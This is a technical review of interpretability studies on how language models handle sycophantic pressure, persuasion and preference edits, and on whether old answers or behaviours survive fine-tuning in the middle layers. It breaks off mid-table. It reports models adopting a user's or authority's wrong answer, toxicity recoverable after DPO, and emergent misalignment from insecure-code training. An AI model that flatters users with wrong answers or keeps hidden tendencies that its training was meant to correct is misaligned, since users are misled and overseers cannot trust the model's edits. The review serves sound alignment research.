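Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the user's opinion at earlier layers. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gave each of the four letters a probability of about 25% up to layer 16, with or without the opinion in the prompt, so the lens alone showed no effect of the opinion in the first half of the network. After that, the probability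 of the correct letter rose in the run without the opinion, and the probability of the user's letter rose in the run with it.

To test this, the researchers took the last token's vector from the run without the opinion and pasted it into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original logit difference between the two answers, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete recovery). The effect began to rise at about layer 12. So the opinion had reached the last token several layers before any answer was readable there, in a form the logit lens could not show.

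A control ruled out the possibility that layer 12 already contained the answer's letter. The researchers wrote a third prompt without any opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one swapped letters, so the model should give a different letter. Pasting in vectors from the original run had almost no effect on this prompt until layer 17. The signal that arrived around layer 12 was therefore specific to the user's opinion.

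Probes could recover the user's answer from the output of a small group of early attention heads, but recovered the correct answer only weakly. Removing a few of these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly intact. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread across more heads. In Llama, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

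This order is almost the reverse of a late overwrite, because the pressure is already present when the model retrieves an answer. Pushback that suggested no answer, such as "Are you sure?", worked differently. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the correct answer that the model had just given. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is closer to overturning an answer, but the model can read the earlier answer in the conversation.

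Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the boldest claim, that an authority's wrong suggestion erases the correct answer. They added hints to medical exam questions, saying that a certain person thought the answer was, say, B. A board-certified physician's hint lowered accuracy much more than a first-year student's. Wang and colleagues had found almost no effect of claimed expertise, but in their study users described their own skill, often in an unrelated subject.

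In runs with the physician's hint, Joswin and colleagues looked for the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. It was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B, or about 53%, 67% and 81% of the way through the networks. They had also trained probes on runs without a hint to identify the correct letter. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell after layer 28 from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

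Such a low score shows that the probes were reading the hinted letter, but it does not show that the hint erased the correct answer. Without the hint, the model answered these questions correctly, so the correct letter was also the letter it was about to give. A probe that had learned to read the upcoming letter would fail in the same way. The hint also came after the question and its options, and these models process each token using only the text before it. The vectors at the question and options were therefore the same with and without the hint, and they kept any information they held about the correct answer. The hint could change only the computation at later positions.

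### Two candidates and one choice

A model can also keep both answers available and choose between them. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placed a persuasive passage before the options of a factual question and looked for the components that changed the answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In a Llama-3 model, the most important was head 24 in layer 17, which copies the identity of the option it attends to most into the vector at the last token.

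On questions where persuasion had worked, the researchers replaced this head's attention pattern with the one from the run without the persuasive passage and left the rest of its input unchanged. This raised the correct answer's probability by 42.1 percentage points. Replacing the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so most of the effect came from the attention pattern. A single feature of each option's tokens largely controls this attention, and earlier heads change that feature in response to keywords in the passage.

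Simple probes could still distinguish the correct option's tokens from those of the option that the passage promoted. At the last token, the main directions of variation showed little sign of any option before layer 17. Someone reading only that token would see no early answer and then a sudden wrong one, although the information needed for the right answer was a few tokens away. Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to these heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models.

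Research on ordinary multiple-choice questions fits this account. As Rana summarises it, a model first picks an option by its content, then links it to a letter. A few middle layers select the letter, and a small set of attention heads then raises its probability.

The layer where this happens depends on the model, so curves from one model are a poor guide to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DoLa, a method that favours tokens whose probability has grown most between an earlier layer and the output. DoLa assumes that correct answers become more probable gradually across layers. The original work on DoLa reported results only for the Llama 1 family, whereas *Steering off Course* covered ten models from seven families.

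On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised the score of Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, left Mistral 7B at 0.48 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. The likely reason is that correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities at first and began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the output with an earlier layer did little to show which answer was right. A flat early curve followed by a sharp rise is therefore normal, even when nothing is pushing the model towards a different answer.

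### A word that rises and then falls

The best evidence that a model can overturn an answer near the output comes from the forbidden-word experiments in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. The study asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer and told it not to use the most natural word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The results below are for prompts where the model would otherwise have given that word with a probability of at least 80%. Where the instruction worked, it lowered the word's average final probability from 0.93 to 0.22. Under the logit lens, the word's probability still rose until about layer 25 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27) and then fell. Where the instruction failed, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86.

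Copying vectors between runs locates the suppression more precisely. The study copied the last token's vector from a run without the instruction into a run with it. In successful cases, copying after layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. The increase was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. So the last two layers could still suppress the word even when the vector after layer 25 came from a run without the instruction, presumably by reading the instruction at earlier tokens.

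Some of the word's early rise may come from the instruction, which has to name the word. The end of the curve is also sensitive to technical errors. The first version of the study applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and the corrected version includes reruns of every experiment. Even so, the reversal appears in the last few layers in both the lens results and the copying experiment. Deng's reworded questions also show a late correction from a wrong answer to a right one.

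Late suppression is harder to establish when a model simply gets something wrong. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes on the word's last token usually recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy, although the models' own answers were close to chance. In Qwen2.5-3B's last two layers, the wrong answer widened its lead in probability over the correct one. The researchers conclude that these layers suppress a count the model has already computed.

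The gap can widen even if the correct count was never the more probable answer. Qwen usually answered "1" regardless of the word, and the gap also grows when "1" becomes more probable. The probes were less accurate at the prompt's final token, where the model has to answer, so part of the information had not reached there, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are at least as consistent with a model falling back on a default answer as with one overturning a correct answer.

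### Telling the mechanisms apart

These experiments involve three mechanisms. In overwriting, the model forms its usual answer and later layers replace it. In prevention, the pressure stops the usual answer from forming. In late selection, both candidates remain available until a later layer selects one, which also happens without pressure. The invented margins below show why these mechanisms are easy to confuse. They assume a 32-layer network, and a positive margin favours the usual answer.

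| Mechanism | Prompt | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Without pressure | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| | With pressure | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| Prevention | Without pressure | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| | With pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Late selection | Without pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| | With pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Subtracting one run from the other gives 0, 0, 0 and 6 for both overwriting and late selection, so the layer where the runs diverge cannot distinguish the two. The run with pressure looks the same for prevention and late selection. Researchers therefore need the curves from both runs to tell the three apart, and only for questions where the answer changed. Averaging in questions where the model resisted the pressure can create an early lead for the usual answer.

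Even both curves may not distinguish overwriting from late selection, because a lens can miss an answer that the model stores along a direction the lens doesn't read. Overwriting would then produce zeros in the middle layers, as late selection does. A probe can help if its training data include many questions where the usual answer differs from the one the model is about to give. Otherwise it may learn to read the upcoming answer instead of the usual one, as the probes in the medical study may have done.

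Establishing overwriting requires a run in which the usual answer leads at the last token but the model ends with the other answer. Under prevention, the pressure should affect the last token before any answer is readable there, as Chen and colleagues found from layer 12. Under late selection, both candidates should remain decodable at their own tokens, and changing only where a head attends should change the choice. One model can combine these mechanisms. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, for example, the persuasive passage altered the options' vectors several layers before the choice at layer 17.

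### From prompts to edited weights

The forbidden-word experiment makes late overwrite plausible, since it shows that a network's last two layers can reverse a strong leaning. It is much weaker evidence that training would produce such a reversal. In all the experiments with a misleading or restrictive prompt, the prompt contained the text that pushed the model toward a different answer, whether that was a false label, a user's opinion or a forbidden word. A plain question about a carbon tax contains no such text, so an edited model's new answer must come from its weights, and false induction heads would have nothing to copy.

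A prompt also changes less of the original computation than an edit does. It doesn't change the weights or the vectors at any token before the added text. An edit can change the vectors at every token and layer, so information that survives a misleading hint may not survive training.

Joswin and colleagues calculated how the physician's hint changed the last token's vector for each question. Adding that change to the run without a hint switched 63–82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average change over all questions switched at most 7%, so a general push towards "the other answer" was not enough. This suggests that an edited model that reverses only some of its choices would also need changes specific to each question in its late layers.

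In Llama-3.1-8B, the answers separated at layers 17 to 19 in three studies that used different prompts, which suggests that the location depends more on the model than on the pressure. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found much the same layer without any pressure. When they applied the logit lens to ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model's accuracy stayed near chance until layer 18 on three of four datasets and then jumped.

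They also fine-tuned Llama and a Qwen model with LoRA on thousands of questions from each dataset. Accuracy rose in seven of eight comparisons, and the jump stayed at the same layer in seven of eight. This training taught correct answers rather than reversing a preference, so other edits might behave differently. But Mazeika and colleagues edited the same Llama model, so its answer letters may well separate near layer 18 wherever in the network the edit acts. Finding an old or new preference before that layer would require reading out the policies themselves, for example with a probe.

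## After training changes the answer, is the old one still readable in the middle layers?

The old answer is still readable in the middle layers of some models, but in others training has changed those layers too. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have decoded a model's preferences layer by layer before and after training that deliberately changed its utilities, which is the most relevant comparison here. Mazeika and colleagues made such an edit but judged it by the model's answers. Sinha and colleagues probed every layer before and after six kinds of preference training, but their probes predicted an outside judge's ratings rather than the models' own choices. The evidence therefore has to come from models that training changed in other ways, such as by removing a fact or reducing toxic language.

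### A wrong leaning behind right answers

The nearest case is Deng's study of 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Deng wrote 278 pairs of prompts in which one detail, such as a negation, changes the right answer from one word to another. An invented example is "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked", each followed by a question about whether the door will open.

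Both prompts in a pair have a margin between the same two words. Deng subtracts one margin from the other at every layer:

$$D_\ell = m_\ell(\text{locked}) - m_\ell(\text{not locked}).$$

The subtraction cancels any general tendency towards "yes" or "no". If the final margin for "no" over "yes" is 3 with the locked door and −2 with the unlocked one, $D$ ends at 5. If the margins at layer 12 are 0.4 and 1.0, $D$ is −0.6 there, and adding "not" has moved the model towards "no" instead of towards "yes". Deng calls this a wrong-dip and records its greatest depth between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. A model whose answers didn't depend on the word "not" would score zero. Noise alone can produce a small dip, because a curve that fluctuates around zero will fall below it somewhere. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the size of a single dip.

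Deng compared the dips across model families by copying middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt, because the logit lens had greatly exaggerated the dips in Llama. At least 97% of each model's final answers were right, but the dips differed. In Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters or more had deeper dips than their base models, by 0.14 at 3 billion and 0.18 at 32 billion. The two smallest sizes showed no clear difference. Tuning deepened the dip by only 0.06 in Mistral-7B, reduced it by 0.03 in Llama-3-8B and had no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. Deng attributes these differences to the developers' training recipes, although the families also differ in pretraining.

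Deng also switched off the last 15% of the layers in Qwen2.5-7B. This changed 11.0% of answers in the third of questions with the deepest dips and none in the third with the shallowest, which supports the idea that late layers correct an earlier leaning toward the wrong answer. But overall accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. Switching off those layers gives the same output as a logit lens reading at 85% depth, so almost all the answers were already right at that point. Most of the correction therefore happened after the middle of the network but before the last few layers.

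### What training on answers alone does to it

Deng then fine-tuned three base models with LoRA in two ways. Output-only training made the right answers more probable. The other method added a penalty whenever the logit lens margin between 30% and 85% depth favoured the wrong answer. The test questions used verbs and sentence patterns that did not appear in the training data. The table shows the average wrong-dip on those questions, again measured by copying vectors into a neutral prompt.

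| | Before training | Output-only training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Output-only training raised accuracy to 100% in all three models, but it also increased the wrong leaning to 2.8 times its original size in the smaller Qwen model and by about two thirds in the larger one. The penalty cut the wrong leaning by 67% in the smaller Qwen model and 70% in the larger, with accuracy of at least 99.6%. Llama had little wrong leaning to begin with, and output-only training didn't add any.

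With the penalty, Qwen learned the same answers from the same data, but with a much smaller contrary leaning than when it was trained on the answers alone. The utility edit likewise scored only the answers to its preference questions.

Accuracy also didn't reveal the internal differences between training methods. In a longer comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, all the methods had reached their full accuracy by step 30, but their internal dips kept diverging after that.

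This is the closest evidence that output training can leave a contrary leaning inside a model, but the training reversed almost no answers. The untrained Qwen models already got about 97% of the test questions right, so the wrong leaning existed before the training but had rarely been their answer. An old preference is different because the original model acted on it, so this evidence doesn't show whether an answer the model used to give can survive in the same way.

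### Training a model to reverse its answers

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on that question, Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to invert their preferences, and both did so with 100% accuracy after 150 steps. The inverted Qwen still had an internal dip of 1.13 towards its old answers. Deng describes the change in Qwen as a late-layer patch over an intact old preference, and the change in Llama as a rewrite in the middle layers.

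The depths make that contrast less dramatic. On average, the last layer that disagreed with the output was 52% of the way through the base Qwen and 64% of the way through the inverted one, or about layers 15 and 18 of 28. For Llama, the figures were 44% and 41%, or about layers 14 and 13 of 32. Qwen's old leaning therefore lasted a few layers longer than the usual wrong leaning, but it disappeared about ten layers before the output, much earlier than it would under a strict late overwrite.

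The dip of 1.13 is also hard to interpret, because Deng does not say whether it comes from the logit lens or from copying vectors. It is far larger than the copying results in the table. If it comes from the lens, the relevant comparison is with the untrained model's dips, which already averaged 0.48 and 0.99 in two groups of questions. Deng describes the inversion experiment in a few sentences and reports no repeated training runs, and the questions seem to have been word choices like the one about the door. The experiment is a good reason to run the full comparison on real preferences in both families, but it can't replace that comparison.

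### Facts and abilities that outlast an edit

Patil, Hase and Bansal had already found old answers inside edited models. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), they edited models such as GPT-J to stop them stating a particular fact, but traces of the fact often remained in the middle layers' activations. Someone with access to those activations and 20 guesses could recover the deleted answer 38% of the time. When the researchers extended the edit to the middle-layer representations, the rate fell to 2.4%, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge.

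This fits well with Deng's penalty. In both studies, an objective that covered only the output left something behind, and one that also covered the middle layers removed most of it. Mazeika and colleagues did nearly the reverse by using a second training term that kept every layer close to the original model on general text. If that constraint carried over to preference questions, the old preference would have been more likely to survive in the middle layers.

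The 38% figure itself doesn't apply to preferences. Finding a deleted answer among 20 candidates is informative when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. A forced choice has only two options, so a list of two candidates would always contain the old answer. The old answer would count as still readable only if it ranked above the new one.

Training against a readout may also just move the information to where that readout can't detect it. Patil and colleagues found that their defences worked less well against attacks they had not designed them for. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model against toxicity probes, after which newly trained probes could still detect toxicity accurately. A model can represent toxicity without any tendency to produce it, so this is not evidence that a habit survived, but it does mean that a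 low reading after such training needs checking with a second method. Deng did this by penalising the logit lens margin and then measuring the result by copying vectors.

Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over older abilities, used a linear probe to recover the outputs their small transformers would have given before fine-tuning. By their definition, a model has an ability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right results for the relevant inputs, even if those results don't reach the output. By analogy, a model would still have its old preference if a linear readout of its middle layers still ranked the carbon tax above the rate rise, whatever the model answered.

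Their letter-counting task made this outcome likely, however, because the model could calculate the new count from the old one. A probe could also have recovered the old count from the new one by subtracting the constant difference between them. Jain and colleagues varied how useful the old ability was for the new task, and they found wrappers where the old ability offered a shortcut that worked on the fine-tuning data but not in general. For preferences, this suggests looking for late overwrite first in edits where the new ranking is easy to calculate from the old one, such as one that reverses every choice about taxes.

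They also found that abilities that seemed lost came back after a few steps of training on some of the original data, and saw similar results in models trained on simple children's stories. This recovery is weaker evidence than the probe because it does not show what the middle layers computed before the retraining.

### Still in the weights, but no longer active

A behaviour can survive in a model's weights even when the model no longer computes it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

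The explanation involves the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains 4,096 units in this model. Each unit has one vector, $k_i$, that determines when it becomes active and another, $v_i$, that it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's feed-forward output for a stream $x$ is

$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that stays close to zero when its input is clearly negative. Lee and colleagues identified units whose $v_i$ vectors made insults and swear words more probable. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, and the same was true of nearly everything else in the model. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, which made $k_i\cdot x$ smaller for the toxic units. The units became less active, so they added less of $v_i$. When the researchers scaled up the $k_i$ vectors of just seven units, the toxicity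 score returned to 0.458.

Here the old answer fades in the middle layers rather than being overwritten late. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that the original model would have continued with a particular swear word and applied the logit lens to both models. Certain layers sharply raised the word's probability in the original model but raised it far less after DPO. A researcher decoding the middle layers might have concluded that the training had removed the old answer, even though changing seven units could bring it back.

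So the absence of an old preference from the middle layers is no guarantee that an edit will last.

Lee and colleagues suggest a reason why their result differs from the localised wrappers Jain and colleagues found. DPO discourages a model from moving far from its reference model, which may favour many small changes over a few large ones, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. This is a conjecture based on two very different experiments, but researchers could test it by making the same preference edit with both methods and comparing the margins at each layer.

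### Changes that reach the middle layers

Some fine-tuning changes the middle layers so much that its subject can be decoded from them even while the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors at each of the first five tokens. They decoded each average into words with Patchscopes and also added it to the model's activations to see how the model's writing changed.

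One of the models had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the sequences nor the test text was about cats. An AI agent given decoded words like these, and allowed to send five prompts to each pair of models, identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the decoded words succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

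The edit therefore changed the middle layers in these models. But an average over thousands of unrelated texts captures only what the edit adds regardless of the text. It can show that the training concerned cats, but not how the model now ranks cats against dogs or whether an earlier preference for dogs is still present.

The traces came partly from the narrow training data. Replacing the activations' component along the average difference with the original model's made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training text. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat training left little or nothing to detect. The utility edit falls between narrow and broad training, because Mazeika and colleagues trained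 on thousands of similar policy questions but also on general text.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model that further training on insecure code had made harmful even in ordinary conversation. At each layer, Giordani took the average difference between the instruction-tuned and base models' activations as a direction and measured where the misaligned model's activations lay along it. In the early layers, they stayed close to the instruction-tuned model's. From about layer 30, they moved gradually towards the base model's, on both harmless and harmful text.

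A change that begins near the middle and keeps growing is hard to explain as a correction confined to the last few layers. However, the measure has only one dimension, so the misaligned model could move towards the base model on that dimension while moving far from both the base and instruction-tuned models on others. Its outputs suggest something like this. For a set of harmless coding answers, the average log probability was −91.1 in the instruction-tuned model, −57.8 in the base model and −39.3 in the misaligned model. If the misaligned model had merely returned to the base model's behaviour, its average would have been closer to −57.8.

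Giordani interprets the drift as the erosion of earlier safety training. If so, instruction tuning had changed the middle layers but left the base model's behaviour easy to restore, much as DPO left GPT-2's toxic units in place.

Training can also add content to the middle layers that affects behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the middle layers while the model was still processing the user's message. When the researchers began the model's reply with words that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". The middle layers thus held a leaning contrary to the text the model was continuing, but the researchers had supplied that text, and training had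 not overturned an answer.

They then tried counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations. That behaviour improved anyway. In those conversations, the lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity", and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement. The new behaviour therefore depended on what the training had added to the middle layers. Finding out whether earlier tendencies remained beside the new content would require decoding both answers to the same choice.

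### Facts, style, refusal and choices

The conflicting results make more sense when grouped by what the training changed. Representations of facts survive best. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. When they copied the base model's activations for a true statement into the post-trained model as it processed a false one, the copied activations almost always had the intended effect. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

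The representation of truth was similarly stable. In Llama, probes trained on the base model's activations were about as accurate on the post-trained models as probes trained on those models, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. But ordinary post-training is not meant to change a model's answers about where cities are, so these representations were not being trained to change. The facts that Patil and colleagues edited are a better comparison with a reversed preference, and the old answers to those were recoverable less than half the time.

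When training changes a model's style, the old answer can fade from the middle layers even if the old weights survive. A shift that is similar for all prompts can make a model more polite or more likely to favor cats, and it can take effect well before the output. In GPT-2, training weakened the toxic wording at the layers that used to promote it.

Refusal changed more than truth did. Du and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activations that makes it refuse requests. Adding the instruction-tuned Llama's own direction made it refuse all the harmless requests in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In a version post-trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the base model's direction still produced refusals 85% of the time. Base Llama rarely refused even harmful requests, so post-training was mostly building a new behaviour.

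Choices between outcomes are the hardest case because an edit has to reverse particular answers, and they also have the thinnest evidence. Deng's inverted Qwen still leaned towards its old answers past the middle of the network, while the inverted Llama seems to have changed somewhat earlier. When Gilg and colleagues applied the original model's preference probe to character-trained versions of Llama, the probe's readings had moved at least partly towards the new preferences, which is further evidence against the middle layers staying unchanged.

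A method from Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, could make the comparison more precise. They split what each layer of a fine-tuned model adds to the residual stream into two parts:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+f^{\text{orig}}_\ell(x_\ell)+\left[f^{\text{edit}}_\ell(x_\ell)-f^{\text{orig}}_\ell(x_\ell)\right].$$

The first addition is what the original layer would have contributed to the same stream, and the bracket is the change due to training. In Llama 2 13B, increasing the bracketed part by 25% raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, so the split captures something relevant to stated opinions. For an edited preference, researchers could measure how far each part moves the margin at each layer. If training overwrites the old answer only in the late layers, the original part would keep adding to that answer through the middle of the network, and the bracket would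 barely affect the margin until near the end.

The split is exact, but an edited model doesn't compute the two parts separately, so an intervention such as cross-patching would still need to confirm a clear result. The analysis would also be worth running on more than one model family. Mazeika and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in which Deng found almost no contrary leaning after output-only training. If the same holds for preferences, a late overwrite is less likely in their edited model than in a Qwen2.5 model trained on the same questions.

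## Which layers does training change, and what if only some are trained?

Ordinary training usually changes a model's activations most in the layers near the output, whatever the training is for, so a late divergence between an original and an edited model is weak evidence of late overwrite. Training only the later layers is more informative because the earlier layers stay the same, so researchers know in advance where the two models can differ.

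### How change grows with depth

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers of BERT, an early language model (*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, 2020). Billa looked for the same pattern in 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. The main measure is Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after centring, rescaling and rotating the two sets of activations to match as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to about 1.41. A straight line fitted through the seven distances has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output.

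The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. When GPT-2 medium was trained further on next-token prediction, for example, the distance was 0.081 a tenth of the way through the network, 0.147 at nine tenths and 0.795 at the output. Some runs gave the lower layers smaller learning rates or froze the bottom half, which favours change in the later layers, but the pattern also held when every layer had the same learning rate.

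The fitted slope can be positive even when the change peaks before the output. In Pythia-160m, trained to produce sentence embeddings, the distance reached 1.18 at 40% depth and fell to 0.571 at the output, but the slope was positive.

None of Billa's runs trained preferences. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) measured the effects of DPO in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between the original and trained models' activations began to grow around the middle of the network and carried through to the later layers. The weights changed most in the middle, with a smaller cluster of changes in Llama's later layers. Activations can keep diverging towards the output even if the later weights change less, because each layer's input includes the effects of changes in earlier layers.

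### How much of this comes from gradient size?

The gradient tells the optimiser how to adjust each weight. Later layers are closer to the output, where training measures the error, and they tend to receive larger updates. To test whether this explains the slope, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer changed by the same fraction of its own size:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001.$$

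This equal-step control rescales each layer's update without changing its direction. If larger updates in late layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear under this control. The results for next-token prediction were mixed.

| | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
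| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

On these figures, update size could account for the whole slope in the smaller Pythia model, about half of it in OPT-1.3B and 40% in CodeGen. In the other three models, the slope became steeper. Across 20 combinations of smaller models and training objectives, the slope stayed positive in 13, though only barely in one.

Those proportions are rough because the control also changed how far the models moved. At 40% depth in Pythia-160m, the distance was 0.088 after ordinary training and 0.956 with equal steps. The control forces sizeable updates on layers that receive almost no training signal, and Billa suggests these updates are mostly noise. It also doesn't stop early changes from accumulating through the network, so a slope that remains under the control doesn't prove that the late layers have a special role.

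### What is a late divergence worth?

If an edit is a late overwrite, the two models' margins should diverge late, but many other edits might also produce a late divergence. Suppose that 30% of preference edits are late overwrites, and that the margins diverge late in 95% of those and in 80% of the rest. A late divergence then raises the probability of late overwrite only from 30% to 34%. An early divergence would be more informative, because it would lower that probability from 30% to about 10%.

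Billa's slopes measure all changes to the activations, but a margin depends on one direction, so the slopes can't give the real percentages. They are still another reason to compare any edit with the control model trained on unrelated data.

The layers that change most may also not matter most for what the model has learned. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on five datasets, then swapped small groups of the original layers back in and measured how much the error rose. The error generally rose most at depths where the model's representations already changed fastest from layer to layer before fine-tuning. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, those were roughly layers 8 to 14 of 32.

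*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the middle layers were stable and the final layers highly sensitive. Yet training only a middle block beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

### What late-only training guarantees

Suppose researchers freeze the embeddings, which turn tokens into the starting vectors $h_0$, and the first $k$ layers, and train only the layers after $k$. Given the same tokens, both models start with the same $h_0$ at every position. Layer 1 has the same weights in both and receives the same input, so $h_1$ is also the same. Repeating the argument gives

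$$h_\ell^{\text{orig}}=h_\ell^{\text{edit}}\quad\text{for every }\ell\le k.$$

Because the layers up to $k$ are frozen, both models compute the same thing there when given identical text. Any probe or lens shared by the two models must therefore give the same reading at those layers, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the readings diverge there, something has gone wrong, such as a different system prompt or a layer that the researchers forgot to freeze. Once the models start writing different reasoning, their text is no longer identical and the readings no longer have to match.

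This guarantee is easy to break by accident in some models. GPT-2, for example, uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding, so training that matrix to change the output scores also changes the starting vectors, and that change can spread through every frozen layer. Freezing the shared matrix, or giving the model separate copies before training, prevents this.

Something similar seems to have happened in Billa's runs with the bottom half frozen. In CodeGen, the distance at a tenth of the network's depth was 0.142, almost as large as the 0.155 without freezing. Frozen layers can't produce a difference like that from identical inputs, so the runs probably still trained the embeddings. Comparing the stored vectors at layer $k$ before decoding would reveal this mistake.

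### A test case with a known answer

Training only the layers after layer 24 provides a simple test of the divergence-layer procedure. The gap must be zero up to layer 24, so the procedure should return layer 25 or later. If it returns layer 30, either it detects changes late or the training had little effect on layers 25 to 29.

Training only layer 25 removes that ambiguity. The later layers are the same in both models, so if the answer changes, the residual stream must already differ after layer 25. A rule that returns layer 30 has missed the start of the change by five layers.

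Researchers could repeat this with layers 9 and 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rule might return a layer near 18 in both cases, because the answer letters usually don't separate before then. If so, letter margins can't distinguish an edit at layer 9 from one at layer 17 in this model.

The same test can measure how much a tuned lens anticipates the answer. The two models' vectors at layer 24 are identical, but a tuned lens fitted to the edited model learns to predict that model's new answers. If the edited model's lens shows the new answer at layer 24 and the original model's lens shows the old one, the difference comes entirely from the lenses.

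However, identical activations don't show that the original model had formed a preference by layer $k$. With $k=2$, the first two layers are unchanged, but they may do little more than represent the words in the question. The edited model retains a readable preference at layer $k$ only if the original had one there. A test case for late overwrite therefore needs a $k$ at which researchers can already decode the original model's preference, including on questions they didn't use to choose $k$.

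### Preference training at the top and the bottom

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested how well a model learns preferences when only a few layers can change. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations, then used DPO on pairs of better and worse replies from UltraFeedback. In separate runs, they trained only the top one or three layers, or the bottom one or three.

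AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers a model's replies to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for reply length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
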